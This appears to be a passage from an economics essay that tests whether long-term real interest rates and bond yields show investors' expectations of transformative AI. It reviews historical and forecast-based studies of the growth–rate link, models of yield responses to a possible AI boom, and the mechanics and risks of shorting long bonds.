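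Hamilton and colleagues concluded that the link between interest rates and growth is weak and that other influences dominate. They stressed financial regulation, trends in inflation, asset bubbles, how heavily people discount the future, and the slow recoveries that follow some recessions. They cautioned against expecting a slowdown in growth to lower rates within a decade or so, but they did not try to forecast growth from rates. Their warning applies to some extent to such forecasts too, because a correlation is the same in both directions. A correlation of 0.23 means that growth accounts for about 5% of the variation in real rates, and vice versa.

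Short-term rates are a poor test of the bond-market argument. A central bank's rate in 1981, for example, reflected its fight against inflation and had little to do with investors' hopes for the year 2000.

### Long-term yields in 19 countries

Central banks have less control over long-term yields. In *Why so low for so long?*, Borio, Disyatat and colleagues (2017) studied 10-year government bond yields in 19 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016, excluding the world wars. Like Lunsford and West, they forecast inflation from its behaviour over the previous 20 years. They then estimated how many percentage points the real yield rose for each point of GDP growth in the same year. A dagger marks the estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level.

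| Period | National growth alone | National growth, allowing for other influences | Average growth across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–2016 | −0.09† | −0.09† | 0.01 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| 1920–1938 | −0.08† | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| 1950–1979 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.21† |
| 1980–2016 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The other influences are population growth, the share of people too young or too old to work, life expectancy, the price of capital goods, and inequality. Data on all of these exist for only 11 of the countries. In an online appendix (2022), Borio and colleagues extended the analysis to 17 countries by leaving out life expectancy and inequality, and got roughly the same results.

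If θ were 1 and people expected each year's growth to last, every figure in the table would be 1, but the largest is 0.21. The figures could be small even with a θ of 1, because a single year's growth is a poor predictor of growth over the decade that a 10-year bond covers. But Borio and colleagues reached similar conclusions using averages over longer periods.

Capital flows offer a better defence of the Ramsey rule. If people expect one country to grow by 5% a year and the rest of the world by 2%, that country's residents will want to borrow and foreigners will want to lend to them. These loans keep the country's real rate close to the world rate, so its rate is a poor guide to its own growth, even though faster growth everywhere would raise rates everywhere. The last column of the table gives some support to this idea, because average growth across countries did better than national growth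 after 1950. However, capital also moved freely between countries before 1914, when average growth made no difference.

The relationship fits the theory best in recent decades. Across the 19 countries, the correlation between the typical real yield and typical GDP growth was −0.28 for 1870–2017 but 0.37 for 1985–2017. From 1980 onwards, an extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with a real yield 0.24 percentage points higher. Seoane (2020), in *The real interest rates across monetary policy regimes*, also found a stable relationship between American real rates and growth in industrial production only after the postwar Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s.

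Borio and colleagues suspect that the apparent relationships between real yields and other variables are coincidental. Real yields fell fairly steadily from the early 1980s, so anything else that rose or fell steadily over the same years will appear to explain them. When the researchers allowed for a straight-line trend, most of the relationships disappeared or changed sign.

The recent data may also deserve more trust. The Federal Reserve capped Treasury bond yields at 2.5% until 1951, and American regulators limited the interest banks could pay on deposits until the 1980s. Many other governments had similar controls. Savers who expected faster growth could not push up yields that the authorities were holding down, so the absence of a link in those years shows little about θ.

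Borio and colleagues proposed that monetary regimes, such as the gold standard and inflation targeting, rather than growth, explained real yields. They estimated that average real yields rose by about two percentage points when Bretton Woods gave way to floating currencies, and fell by about one when central banks began to target inflation. But most countries changed regime at about the same time, so other changes in those years could have caused these shifts. Borio and colleagues included their conclusion about regimes in the abstract of a December 2019 draft, but left it out of the abstract of the version published in 2022, where they emphasised the interest rates of financially dominant countries instead.

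They had also tested that second idea in 2017. Their measure of monetary policy was the part of British short-term rates (American rates after the First World War) that growth, demographics and the other influences could not explain. When it was one percentage point higher, real long-term yields in other countries were about 0.3 points higher. But this unexplained part need not be monetary policy. It could include investors' expectations about world growth, which a single year's growth figures would largely not reflect.

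Grigoli, Platzer and Tietz found more support for the link in *Low for (Very) Long?*, which reports that productivity growth is strongly correlated with changes in the neutral rate in advanced economies. The neutral rate is the real rate at which an economy neither overheats nor slumps. Economists can't observe it, so they infer it with a model. The best-known method assumes that the economy's potential growth is one of the rate's two components. When Borio and colleagues applied that method to the United States and Britain, growth became a significant influence, but they pointed out that the assumption guaranteed this. Correlations between growth and estimated neutral rates are therefore weaker evidence than correlations with market yields.

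### Default risk and the oldest records

Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing (2024) studied real interest rates since the fourteenth century. They averaged long-term borrowing costs across eight countries, giving larger economies more weight, and subtracted average inflation over the previous seven years. Real rates fell slowly over the centuries, with clear breaks only in 1349, during the Black Death, and in 1557, when the Spanish crown defaulted. Economic growth rose as rates fell, so the two were negatively correlated. On this view, the late twentieth century, when they moved together, was the exception.

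The Ramsey rule describes a safe interest rate, but these loans were not safe, as the break in 1557 illustrates. Suppose that ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and the economy does not grow, and that each year there is a 4% chance that the king defaults and repays nothing. Lenders will want a yield of about 5%. Centuries later, the economy grows by 2% a year and the government always pays, so the yield is 3%. The safe rate has risen from 1% to 3%, as the rule predicts, but the recorded yield has fallen by about two points.

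Default remained common long after the Middle Ages. Hamilton and colleagues cite a data set in which only six countries, among them the United States, Canada and Denmark, never defaulted on their foreign debt. Even American lenders suffered a similar loss when the government left the gold standard in 1933. Default risk is one reason Hamilton and colleagues give for the fall in the average American real rate, from 4.2% before the First World War to 1.3% since the Second.

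People also used to die younger. Between 1850 and 2000, a 20-year-old American man's expected age at death rose from 58 to about 76. A short life, like a risk of extinction, gives people less reason to save. If default risk and impatience both declined while growth increased, rates could fall over the centuries even if faster growth was pushing them up. A simple correlation cannot separate these effects, so longer records do not necessarily give a better estimate of θ.

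### How weak is the link?

These studies are good evidence that growth explains little of the movement in real rates, but much weaker evidence that rates do not respond to growth at all. Suppose θ is 1, and that expected growth typically varies by half a percentage point from one business cycle to the next, while everything else that affects the real rate typically moves it by two points. The correlation between expected growth and the real rate would then be only 0.24, almost the same as Hamilton and colleagues found over 29 American cycles. With only seven cycles, as in their quarterly data, the estimate would be negative by chance about three times in ten.

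The link appears weak, and its strength varies with the interest rate and the time horizon. Short-term policy rates show no reliable relationship with growth over a business cycle or a decade. Long-term government yields show almost no relationship with growth over the full period since 1870, but a weakly positive one in recent decades, when governments in rich countries rarely defaulted and interfered less with yields, the conditions closest to those in which TIPS trade. Averages over 30 years or more should suit the Ramsey rule best, but they leave very few independent observations, and the most favourable result depends on including Australia.

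None of the five main studies uses inflation-linked bonds, so they do not directly contradict Halperin's slope of about one. But they make it less convincing, because his estimate comes from a few recent decades in which real yields and growth could have moved together by coincidence. If the 10-year real yield rose by a percentage point, an investor would have little historical basis for raising a forecast of the next decade's growth.

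## What changes when growth forecasts replace realised growth

The Ramsey rule relates real interest rates to the growth people expect, so comparing rates with realised growth can make the rule appear to fail. In June 2007, shortly before the financial crisis, the 10-year TIPS yield averaged 2.69%. Few buyers can have foreseen how badly the American economy would do over the next ten years, so the yield could not reflect it. An economist who compares that yield with the growth that followed will find a high real rate before a weak decade, even if the rate was consistent with what people expected in June 2007.

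### How surprises hide the effect of expected growth

Suppose θ is 1 and expected growth over ten years has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which means that it is typically about half a point above or below its average. Actual growth then differs from the forecast by a surprise with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. An economist who estimates θ from yields and realised growth will get:

θ × 0.5² / (0.5² + 1.0²) = 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2

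Investors could forecast only a fifth of the variation in realised growth, so yields seem to respond to expected growth only a fifth as strongly as they really do. The understatement is greater with growth over a single year, which is harder to predict. If the unpredicted part of one-year growth had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a true θ of 1 would be estimated as 0.06.

Surprises in growth could therefore explain the small positive estimates in earlier studies of long-term yields, the largest of which was 0.21. They can't explain the negative estimates, because surprises shrink an estimate towards zero without changing its sign. The negative estimates must have another cause, such as default risk, controls on interest rates or chance.

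The standard deviations in this example are assumptions. If expected growth and surprises both had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, a θ of 1 would appear as 0.5, and the weak historical results would be stronger evidence against a θ of 1. To estimate the actual standard deviations, economists need a record of what people expected at the time.

### Real rates and ten-year forecasts

For their November 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues used forecasts from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters. Their data contain ten-year forecasts of GDP, consumption and inflation for 89 countries over about 30 years. Consensus Economics collected these forecasts twice a year before 2014 and has collected them quarterly since.

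For 14 countries, they measured real rates using yields on 10-year inflation-linked bonds. For the wider group, they subtracted the inflation that forecasters expected from yields on ordinary 10-year bonds. Most earlier studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which can be misleading when inflation is changing quickly. In September 2023, American prices had risen 3.7% in a year, but professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.7%. An ordinary bond yielding 4.5% would then have a real yield of 0.8% by the old method and 1.8% by the new one.

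The table gives the estimated rise in the real rate for each extra percentage point of expected growth. This equals θ if growth forecasts are uncorrelated with everything else that affects rates. The figures in brackets are R², the share of the variation in real rates that growth forecasts account for.

| What the estimate compares | Inflation-linked, GDP | Inflation-linked, consumption | Ordinary bonds, GDP | Ordinary bonds, consumption |
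|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 (0.21) | 0.65 (0.27) | 0.19 (0.01) | 0.19 (0.01) |
| Changes between consecutive surveys | 0.99 (0.06) | 0.50 (0.02) | 0.42 (0.01) | 0.23 (0.01) |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 (0.03) | 0.44 (0.05) | 0.33 (0.01) | 0.28 (0.02) |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 (0.03) | 0.63 (0.10) | 0.89 (0.04) | 0.82 (0.08) |

Chow and colleagues included GDP as well as consumption because the people who trade bonds may not be typical consumers, and GDP might be a better guide to their prospects.

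All 16 estimates are positive, and 15 differ from zero at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the 12 estimates based on changes most, because they think the level of a country's real rate is hard to measure. Those 12 average 0.53, or 0.56 for inflation-linked bonds alone. These results support the Ramsey rule much better than the historical studies do.

The evidence supports a θ of 1 less strongly. Given the draft's margins of error, only three of the 16 estimates are compatible with that value at the 95% level. In 2026 Halperin gave a slope of about one, nearly twice the 2023 average, although he may have been drawing on later work.

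The low R² values are a bigger problem for anyone trying to infer growth expectations from yields. Dividing R² by the estimate in the table reverses the regression and gives how much higher growth forecasts tend to be when the real rate is one point higher. For inflation-linked yields and consumption forecasts, the difference is 0.42 points in levels and 0.16 points for changes over five years. Based on the five-year figure, the 1.1-point rise in the 10-year real yield between January 2023 and August 2026 would normally go with an increase of less than 0.2 points in the growth forecast.

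### Adjusting for default

To remove the effect of default risk from yields, Chow and colleagues used credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a government defaults. They had prices for 62 countries. A swap that costs 1% of the insured debt each year implies a default probability of about 22% over ten years, if lenders recover 60% of what they are owed.

The draft then subtracts the annual probability of default from the bond's yield, which seems to be too large a correction. A lender who recovers 60% after a default loses only 40%, so the expected loss is about 1% a year, the same as the price of the swap. The annual probability of default is higher, between 2.2% and 2.5% depending on the method.

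Subtracting too much for default risk could create a false link between growth and real rates. Suppose a recession scare raises a government's real yield from 5% to 6% and the cost of insuring its debt from 1% to 2%. The safe rate stays at 4%, but the draft's method would show it falling by 0.7 to 1.4 points. If forecasters cut their growth forecasts during the same scare, lower expected growth would appear to have reduced the real rate.

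Chow and colleagues tried subtracting the price of the swap instead, and report that their results remained significant and in the same direction. This is reassuring about the sign of θ, but they don't give the new estimates, so its size is less certain than it appears in the table. They also say that some adjustment for default is essential to the results. They acknowledge that swaps in dollars may be a poor guide to the risk on bonds in a government's own currency. This probably affects the emerging economies in the larger sample most, and may help explain why the estimates in levels are only about a third as large for ordinary bonds.

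### The planned test using patents

Growth forecasts and interest rates can move together without one causing the other. In a recession, for example, a central bank cuts rates while forecasters lower their expectations for growth over the next decade. To isolate the effect of expectations, Chow and colleagues planned to use news about valuable patents, building on work by the economist Leonid Kogan and co-authors. Such news should raise expected growth, but it has little to do with a central bank's decisions or an ageing population. If real rates rose after such news, higher growth expectations would be the likely reason.

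In the November 2023 draft, this section contains a one-sentence description and the words "In progress", but the abstract already says that higher growth expectations "cause" higher real rates. The December 2024 abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), makes the same causal claim and doesn't mention patents.

Andrews and Farboodi summarise the June 2026 version more cautiously, as showing that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with both expected and realised growth across countries. Neither of these later accounts gives a result from the patent test, so the case that expectations cause rates to move still rests mainly on theory.

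### Real yields and later growth in four countries

To test whether real yields predict growth, Chow and colleagues returned to the four-country comparison in their original essay. They compared inflation-linked yields on the last trading day of each year with average GDP growth over the life of the bond. The 10-year yields began in 1985 for the United Kingdom, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States, and the growth data ran to 2022. They made the same comparison over 15 and 20 years for the United Kingdom and the United States.

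On their fitted line, growth over the next decade rises about one-for-one with the 10-year yield. They take this as evidence that the growth expectations behind the yields were rational.

The roughly 80 ten-year observations contain far less information than their number suggests, because those for neighbouring years share nine years of growth. Without overlaps, the United Kingdom and Canada have three ten-year periods each, and Australia and the United States have two each. These ten periods are not independent either, because growth in the four countries moves together. For 20-year growth, the United States has four observations, all of which include the years from 2003 to 2019.

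The line is also steeper than the results from forecasts imply. Because growth is now the outcome, surprises in growth scatter the points around the line without flattening it, though other influences on yields do flatten it. If growth forecasts were accurate on average, the earlier results for inflation-linked yields and consumption imply that a yield one percentage point higher should precede growth about 0.4 points faster, less than half the slope that Chow and colleagues found. Differences in the countries and years covered may explain some of the gap. Yields and growth may also have both fallen over these decades for partly separate reasons.

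### A shared decline in rates and growth

Real rates fell for many reasons. Rachel and Smith, in *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, estimate that they can explain about 4 percentage points of a 4.5-point fall. They attribute some of the long-term decline to slower expected growth, but more to changes in saving and investment. People saved more because of demographic change and rising inequality, and companies needed to borrow less because capital goods had become cheaper.

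Ageing also slows total GDP growth, because it leaves fewer workers. The Consensus forecasts are for total GDP rather than GDP per person, so a country with slower expected population growth could have lower growth forecasts and lower real rates even if θ were close to zero.

A shared trend most weakens the comparisons in levels and the four-country chart. It affects the estimates based on changes less, because a steady decline lowers the real rate by the same amount between every pair of surveys, and the regression removes that amount. For inflation-linked bonds, the decline was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points every five years when growth forecasts stayed the same. After allowing for this decline, changes in forecasts were still associated with changes in real rates. This answers much of the objection Borio and colleagues raised about straight-line trends, at least for the period since inflation-linked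 bonds became common.

The regressions don't remove shocks that affect many countries at once. In a global recession, forecasters may cut their growth forecasts everywhere while central banks cut rates everywhere. That one event would then appear in the data as many confirmations of the Ramsey rule. The draft's margins of error allow for rates and forecasts that change slowly, but the draft mentions no allowance for shocks shared across countries. The true margins are probably wider, which makes a θ of 1 more plausible but a much lower value harder to rule out.

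More recent data could provide a better test because rates have stopped falling. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, report that many estimates of the American neutral rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and call the cause a puzzle. The case for a link would be stronger if long-term growth forecasts rose at the same time. If they stayed flat, the earlier correlation would look more like a coincidence.

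### Forecasters, investors and unusual cases

The forecasters who answer Consensus surveys may not be the investors who set bond prices. If their forecasts contain random errors as large as the variation in investors' own expectations, a true θ of 1 will be estimated as 0.5, close to the draft's average. Surprises lower the estimate in the same way. But forecasters may also revise their long-term views too slowly. If investors raise their growth forecasts by one point and the survey average rises by only half a point, the estimate will be twice the true θ.

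Forecasters don't always expect slower growth to lower interest rates. The San Francisco Fed's *Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?* describes a period when private forecasters reduced their long-run growth forecasts but left their projections of the real short-term rate unchanged. Federal Reserve policymakers and the Congressional Budget Office did expect slower growth to lower rates. Well-informed people can therefore disagree about the effect of growth on rates even when they agree about growth. However, one such period doesn't refute the results from 89 countries, and projections of short-term rates are not market yields.

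Chow and colleagues also dropped cases in which the growth forecast changed by more than 0.5 percentage points between surveys, or the real rate by more than 3 points, because default risk is especially hard to measure in turbulent times. They report that the estimates keep their signs and mostly remain significant when these cases are included, but the appendix they cite for this is missing from the draft. The exclusions did not necessarily inflate θ, because leaving out large movements in real rates tends to make the estimated response smaller.

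Still, large forecast revisions are the closest thing in the data to investors suddenly expecting an AI boom, and after the exclusions no forecast changes by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys. Ten-year growth forecasts have never been close to 30% a year, even for the fastest-growing emerging economies, so the sample has no example of how real rates behave when people expect growth that fast.

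## Whether a weak historical link matters when expected growth is very large

Ten-year growth forecasts usually move by a fraction of a percentage point, whereas transformative AI would raise growth by about 28 points. Defenders of the bond-market argument rely on this difference. Chow and colleagues accept that ageing populations and longer retirements have also moved real rates, but they expect a boom of 30% a year to "drown out the impact of any other factors". They repeat the claim in the academic draft, and Halperin's gut check uses the same reasoning. If they are right, it hardly matters that growth explained so little of past movements in interest rates.

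This reply clearly holds in some cases. Suppose that θ is 1 and that everything other than growth typically moves the real rate by two points. If investors became certain of 30% growth for the whole life of a bond, its yield would rise by 28 points, 14 times that typical movement. But the reply depends on how the historical link is weak, and on how much of the 28-point rise would appear in bond yields today.

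### Noise, a small slope or no stable relationship

Economists who call the link weak may mean that it is noisy. Each extra percentage point of expected growth might raise the real rate by a full point, even if wars, inflation and central banks move the rate much more.

Noise in the historical link matters less when expected growth is very large. In the draft's five-year comparison of inflation-linked bonds, consumption forecasts accounted for 10% of the variation in real rates, so other influences typically moved rates about three times as much as changes in forecasts did. If investors revised their growth forecasts by ten times the usual amount, the effect on rates would be more than three times the typical effect of everything else.

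This assumes that AI would leave the other influences at their usual size. AI could instead make incomes more unequal or the future more uncertain, and both can lower the safe rate. Andrews and Farboodi also mention the possibility, from work by Kung and co-authors, that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and makes Treasury bonds safer. This can lower Treasury yields by no more than the compensation for default they already contain, a limit that doesn't apply to precautionary saving.

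The link might also be weak because the slope is small. If each point of expected growth adds only 0.2 points to the real rate, the one-year rate during the boom is still 7% when ρ is 1%. Real rates in the data that Chow and colleagues used for their essay never went above 5%. Large growth can therefore partly make up for a small slope. With θ at 0.2, growth would have to reach about 140% a year to have the same effect as 30% growth with θ at 1.

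Finally, there may be no stable relationship between growth and interest rates. In that case, larger expected growth widens the disagreement between estimates from different samples without giving any reason to prefer one of them. Borio and colleagues found that an extra point of growth went with a real yield 0.09 points lower over the whole period since 1870, but 0.21 points higher between 1950 and 1979, using average growth across countries. For 28 extra points of growth, these estimates imply a fall of 2.5 points and a rise of 5.9. Hansen and Seshadri's average estimate would give a fall of about ten points.

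All 16 estimates from growth forecasts were positive, which is a reason to expect a positive slope. But they cover only about 30 years, and the relationship changed in earlier periods, so it could change again.

### How much of the boom reaches a 30-year yield

In the example used earlier, investors expect 20 ordinary years with growth of 2% and think there is some chance that growth will be 30% in the following ten. Because investors average the bond's price over the two futures, the boom raises the 30-year yield by:

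−ln[1 − p(1 − e^(−2.8θ))] / 30

Here p is the probability of the boom, and 2.8 is the total extra growth from ten years at an extra 28 percentage points a year. If p is 50% and θ is 0.56, the repayment is worth 21% as much in the boom as in the ordinary future, so a 50% chance of the boom lowers the bond's price by about 40%. Spread over 30 years, that raises the yield by 1.7 percentage points a year.

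The table repeats the calculation for three values of θ. The lowest, 0.2, is close to the smallest estimates from growth forecasts. The middle value, 0.56, is the average for changes in inflation-linked yields, and the highest, 1, is the value in Chow and colleagues' model. The results are in percentage points, with ρ at 1%.

| Chance of the boom | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.56 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
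| 50% | 0.80 | 1.68 | 2.11 |
| 90% | 1.63 | 4.15 | 6.22 |
| 100% | 1.87 | 5.23 | 9.33 |

These increases have to stand out from the yield's ordinary movements. The next table uses FRED's annual averages of the 30-year TIPS yield from 2010 to 2025. The typical change is a root mean square, which gives more weight to large movements than a simple average.

| Time between annual averages | Typical change, up or down | Largest change |
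|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.5 points | 1.0 points (2022 to 2023) |
| Three years | 1.1 points | 2.4 points (2021 to 2024) |
| Five years | 1.1 points | 2.6 points (2020 to 2025) |

A 10% chance of the boom would not be detectable in the yield at any of the three slopes, because it would raise the yield by less than the typical change from one year to the next. A 50% chance would raise it by less than a typical three-year change if θ is 0.2, by about one and a half times that change if θ is 0.56, and by nearly twice that change if θ is 1. Even the largest of these increases is smaller than the actual rise between 2021 and 2024, which most commentators explain without mentioning AI.

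The boom is enormous in all these cases, but if it has a 50% chance of happening, it cannot raise the 30-year yield by more than 2.3 percentage points, however fast the economy grows. That effect is too small to obscure a movement of 2.4 points.

Sixteen years of data give only weak evidence of how large an ordinary change in yields is. The three-year changes overlap, and the three largest all end in 2023 or later. Among the ten that end by 2022, the typical change is only 0.6 points, so an increase of 1.7 points would look unusual. Investors could have begun to price in AI after 2022, which is a reason to use only the earlier changes for comparison. But anyone who does so for that reason must accept that the recent rise in yields may reflect expectations of AI, which undermines the claim that yields show no such expectations.

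How far an ordinary yield should change someone's mind depends on θ. Suppose an observer considers two possibilities equally likely, that investors see an even chance of the ten-year boom or that they expect no boom. Suppose also that other influences scatter the yield around its expected level in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the yield is exactly at the level expected without AI, the probability that investors see an even chance of a boom falls from 50% to 43% if θ is 0.2, to 24% if θ is 0.56, and to 14% if θ is 1.

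The observer's probability that investors see a 10% chance stays at 49% or more whatever the slope. The observer's probability that investors are 90% sure falls to 25% when θ is 0.2 and to less than 0.1% when θ is 0.56. An ordinary yield is therefore very weak evidence against investors seeing a modest chance, but strong evidence against their being nearly certain, at least when θ is well above 0.2.

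This calculation favors the bond-market argument in one respect. The 30-year yield averaged 1.1% from 2010 to 2025 and was close to 3% in August 2026. If that average is taken as normal, the 2026 yield is easier to explain with the boom than without it.

Halperin conceded in the Mercatus Center interview that growth of 5% would be hard to read from interest rates. If investors were certain that growth would be 5% instead of 2% for the next 30 years, the 30-year yield would rise by 1.7 percentage points with θ at 0.56, the same amount as for a 50% chance of the ten-year boom. With θ at 1, the yield would rise by 3 points for steady 5% growth and by only 2.1 for the 50% chance of a boom. If long yields cannot show that investors expect 5% growth, they cannot reliably show that investors see a 50% chance of explosive growth in the 2040s and 2050s either.

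### Extrapolating far beyond the data

All these figures assume that θ stays the same however rich people become. No historical sample can confirm this, because growth forecasts for different countries differ by only a few percentage points. Three extra points of growth a year would make people about 35% richer after a decade than they would otherwise have been, whereas the boom would make them 16 times as rich.

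Chow and colleagues acknowledge in the essay that a straight line fitted to past data may not be reasonable for a change as large as transformative AI, which is one reason they use a model based on the Euler equation. The model avoids the fitted line, but it assumes θ is constant, so it also extrapolates beyond anything economists have observed.

Even if θ is 0.56 over the whole range of past experience, past data would look the same whether the relationship flattened or steepened beyond that range. It would flatten if new goods stopped marginal utility from falling further once people were twice as rich as they would have been without AI. An even chance of the boom would then add only 0.6 points to the 30-year yield. The relationship would steepen if people eventually had everything they wanted and an extra dollar was worth nothing to them, as Andrews and Farboodi suggest could happen in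 a "post-scarcity" economy. The same chance of the boom would then add 2.3 points.

Chow and colleagues also looked at one sample with much more variation, comparing ordinary 10-year interest rates in 39 rich countries since 1954 with later growth in nominal GDP, which includes inflation. They found a strong positive relationship but consider it much weaker evidence than the results for inflation-linked bonds. Inflation can account for much of the variation in nominal growth, and lenders want compensation for inflation whatever they think about future living standards. The risk of default also distorts the comparison. Greece had high interest rates before years in which its nominal GDP shrank, because lenders feared they would not be repaid.

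A better test would use places where real growth was unusually fast. Chow and colleagues suggest Britain's Industrial Revolution, China and the "East Asian Tigers", but say credible data on real interest rates are hard to obtain. Even good records might show little about savers' expectations. China, for example, capped the interest banks could pay on deposits during its fastest decades of growth. Growth of 10% a year is also only a third of what the argument requires.

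Without suitable data, people have to decide how far to trust the theory. The case for trusting it is that its main assumption is modest. Someone who expects to be 16 times richer probably has less need to save, whatever a regression on small forecast changes shows. People may also ignore small changes. If growth is half a point faster than expected for a decade, they will end up about 5% richer, and few households would change their budgets for that. A forecast of explosive growth would be much harder to ignore, so the response could be stronger than in past data.

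Several different models also give the same result. In their academic draft, Chow and colleagues examine economies with a single household, economies where people face individual risks they cannot insure, and economies where each generation saves for its own retirement. In the standard version of each, with θ at 1, an extra point of growth adds one point to the real rate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models assume that people value extra consumption less as they grow richer. If new goods or competition with neighbours made that less true, all the models would be wrong for the same reason.

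Critics can reply that the theory already performs poorly under ordinary growth, so it is a poor basis for precise claims about growth 15 times faster than usual. Estimates of its central parameter, θ, vary widely. Best and co-authors (2020), whom Chow and colleagues cite, studied borrowers near the loan sizes at which mortgage rates jump, and their estimate corresponds to a θ of 10. With ρ at 1% and growth of 2%, that implies a real interest rate of 21%. The bond data suggest a θ of about 0.5, and historical studies often find no positive relationship between growth and real interest rates.

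The critics are more convincing when the argument depends on the exact size of the effect. The theory is still useful when people expect extremely high growth, because even a very low θ then implies a large increase in yields. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to explain why yields would barely respond, not just why they would respond less than economists usually assume.

### Beliefs that ordinary yields can exclude

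The conclusion about very short timelines doesn't depend on θ being close to 1. In Chow and colleagues' model, the five-year timeline adds 13 percentage points to the 30-year rate when θ is 1, and still adds about four when θ is 0.2. Even with the lower θ, a 30-year yield of 3% would mean that the yield without AI was about −1%, lower than any monthly average in the FRED record since 2010.

Their conclusion about Cotra's timeline is less secure. That timeline adds about three percentage points to the 30-year rate when θ is 1 but only about 1.5 when θ is 0.2, which is well within the range of recent three-year changes. Ordinary yields are therefore evidence against Cotra's timeline if θ is near 1, but they cannot rule it out if θ is closer to the historical estimates.

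Current yields are also hard to reconcile with investors being nearly certain of an early boom. If investors were 90% sure that growth would reach 30% in ten years and stay there for the next twenty, the 30-year yield would rise by 3.1 points with θ at 0.2, 6.6 with θ at 0.56 and 7.6 with θ at 1. All three increases exceed the largest five-year change in the table.

If investors expect the boom even sooner, shorter bonds are more revealing. A 50% chance that growth will jump to 30% after five years adds 1.3, 3.2 or 4.7 points to the 10-year yield at the same three values of θ. But the 10-year yield also moves a lot for other reasons. The American 10-year real yield was below −1% in March 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%, a rise large enough to hide the smallest of these effects but not the other two.

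The belief must also be common among people who control a lot of money. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as, crudely, an average of investors' views weighted by wealth. If investors with a tenth of the wealth were certain of the ten-year boom and everyone else thought it impossible, the effect would be roughly the same as if all investors gave it a 10% chance, or 0.3 points at most. Yields could therefore look ordinary even if a wealthy minority were certain that AI will transform the economy.

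The effect on interest rates also depends on whether the gains would be widely shared. Chow and colleagues argue that even if only a few people became rich, their wish to spend some of that wealth early would be the main influence on the interest rate. They also argue that growth of 30% is unlikely without benefits across the economy. The first argument is strongest when the boom is nearly certain, because if it has only a 50% chance of happening, the future winners can borrow little against their expected wealth.

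Ordinary yields are consistent with investors seeing a 10% chance of a boom in the 2040s or 2050s, even if θ is 1. They are also consistent with a 50% chance if θ is near 0.2, or if other influences are lowering yields by one or two percentage points. They are consistent, too, with a boom that investors expect only after the bond matures.

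## Whether investors who expect transformative AI can profit by betting against long bonds

If most investors underestimate the chance of transformative AI, long-term real yields are too low. Investors who see this should be able to profit by selling long bonds, and their selling would push yields up. The bond-market argument depends on such trades to make prices reflect the beliefs of a well-informed minority. Chow and colleagues recommend the trade to people who expect transformative AI soon, and mention that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written about betting against 30-year government bonds himself.

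### How the trade works

A trader can bet against a bond by selling it short, which means borrowing the bond and selling it. Suppose an inflation-linked bond with a real yield of 3% makes a single payment of $100, in today's money, in 30 years.

1. The trader borrows the bond from its owner and sells it for $40.66.
2. She leaves the proceeds with her broker as collateral and adds some of her own money, called margin, to cover possible losses. Assume that the margin is 30% of the bond's price, or $12.20.
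3. While the trade is open, she pays the owner a fee and owes any interest or inflation adjustment on the bond. Her collateral earns the short-term interest rate.
4. She eventually buys the bond back and returns it. If the yield has risen, it costs her less than she sold it for.

If the yield immediately rises by 2.3 percentage points, the price halves to $20.39 and she gains about $20. The yield would rise that much if other investors came to believe there was a 50% chance that money would be worthless before the bond matured.

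Waiting for yields to rise costs the trader money. If the yield stays at 3%, the bond's price rises by 3% a year as repayment approaches. If the collateral earns 2% a year after inflation and fees, the trade loses about 1% a year. The table gives the trader's result in today's dollars.

| Years since the sale | If the yield then rises by 2.3 points | If the yield has not moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20.3 | 0 |
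| 5 | +18.4 | −2.3 |
| 10 | +15.0 | −5.2 |
| 15 | +9.7 | −8.9 |
| 20 | +1.8 | −13.4 |

The gain shrinks mainly because the price of a bond with fewer years left is less sensitive to changes in its yield. The trader can avoid this by switching to a new 30-year bond every year, which keeps the possible gain at about half the value of the position.

If yields instead fell by one percentage point, the bond's price would rise to $54.88 and she would lose $14.22, which is more than her margin. She would have to find more cash or the broker would close the trade. Long-term real yields were below zero for most of 2020 and 2021, so a trader who was right about AI could easily have run out of money before yields recovered.

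For ordinary investors, Chow and colleagues suggest selling short a fund that holds long-term TIPS. The fund has a duration of 20 years, which means its price falls by roughly 20% when yields rise by one point, so they estimate that a three-point rise would cut its value by 60%. This approximation exaggerates large losses. After the same rise, a single payment due in 20 years would lose about 45% of its value. Chow and colleagues also list funds that bet against ordinary Treasury bonds, but those profit from higher expected inflation as well as from higher real yields.

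Anyone who bet against long bonds in January 2023 has done well. A 30-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment of $100 would have cost about $65 at that month's yield and about $46 at the yield in August 2026. Inflation and monetary policy probably caused most of the rise in yields, so the trade's success does not show that other investors came to expect transformative AI.

### The objection that the profit comes too late

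In *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, Jakob (2023) argues that investors who expect transformative AI soon have no reason to bet against long bonds. The bet ties up their money until AI arrives, and by then they will be either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. He defines transformative AI by these two outcomes only for the sake of argument, and thinks many investors expect futures in which savings still have some value.

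He illustrates the problem with an imaginary machine that pays out $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. The payment is useless to whoever owns the machine on the last day, so nobody should buy it then. Nobody should buy it the day before either, since they could not resell it, and the same applies to every earlier day. By this reasoning the machine is worthless today, unless its owner can sell it to someone who has not worked this out.

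Jakob thinks the sensible response is to consume more now. But even a billionaire can't consume enough to affect interest rates. He estimates that the world's balance sheets total $500 trillion or more and that tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved.

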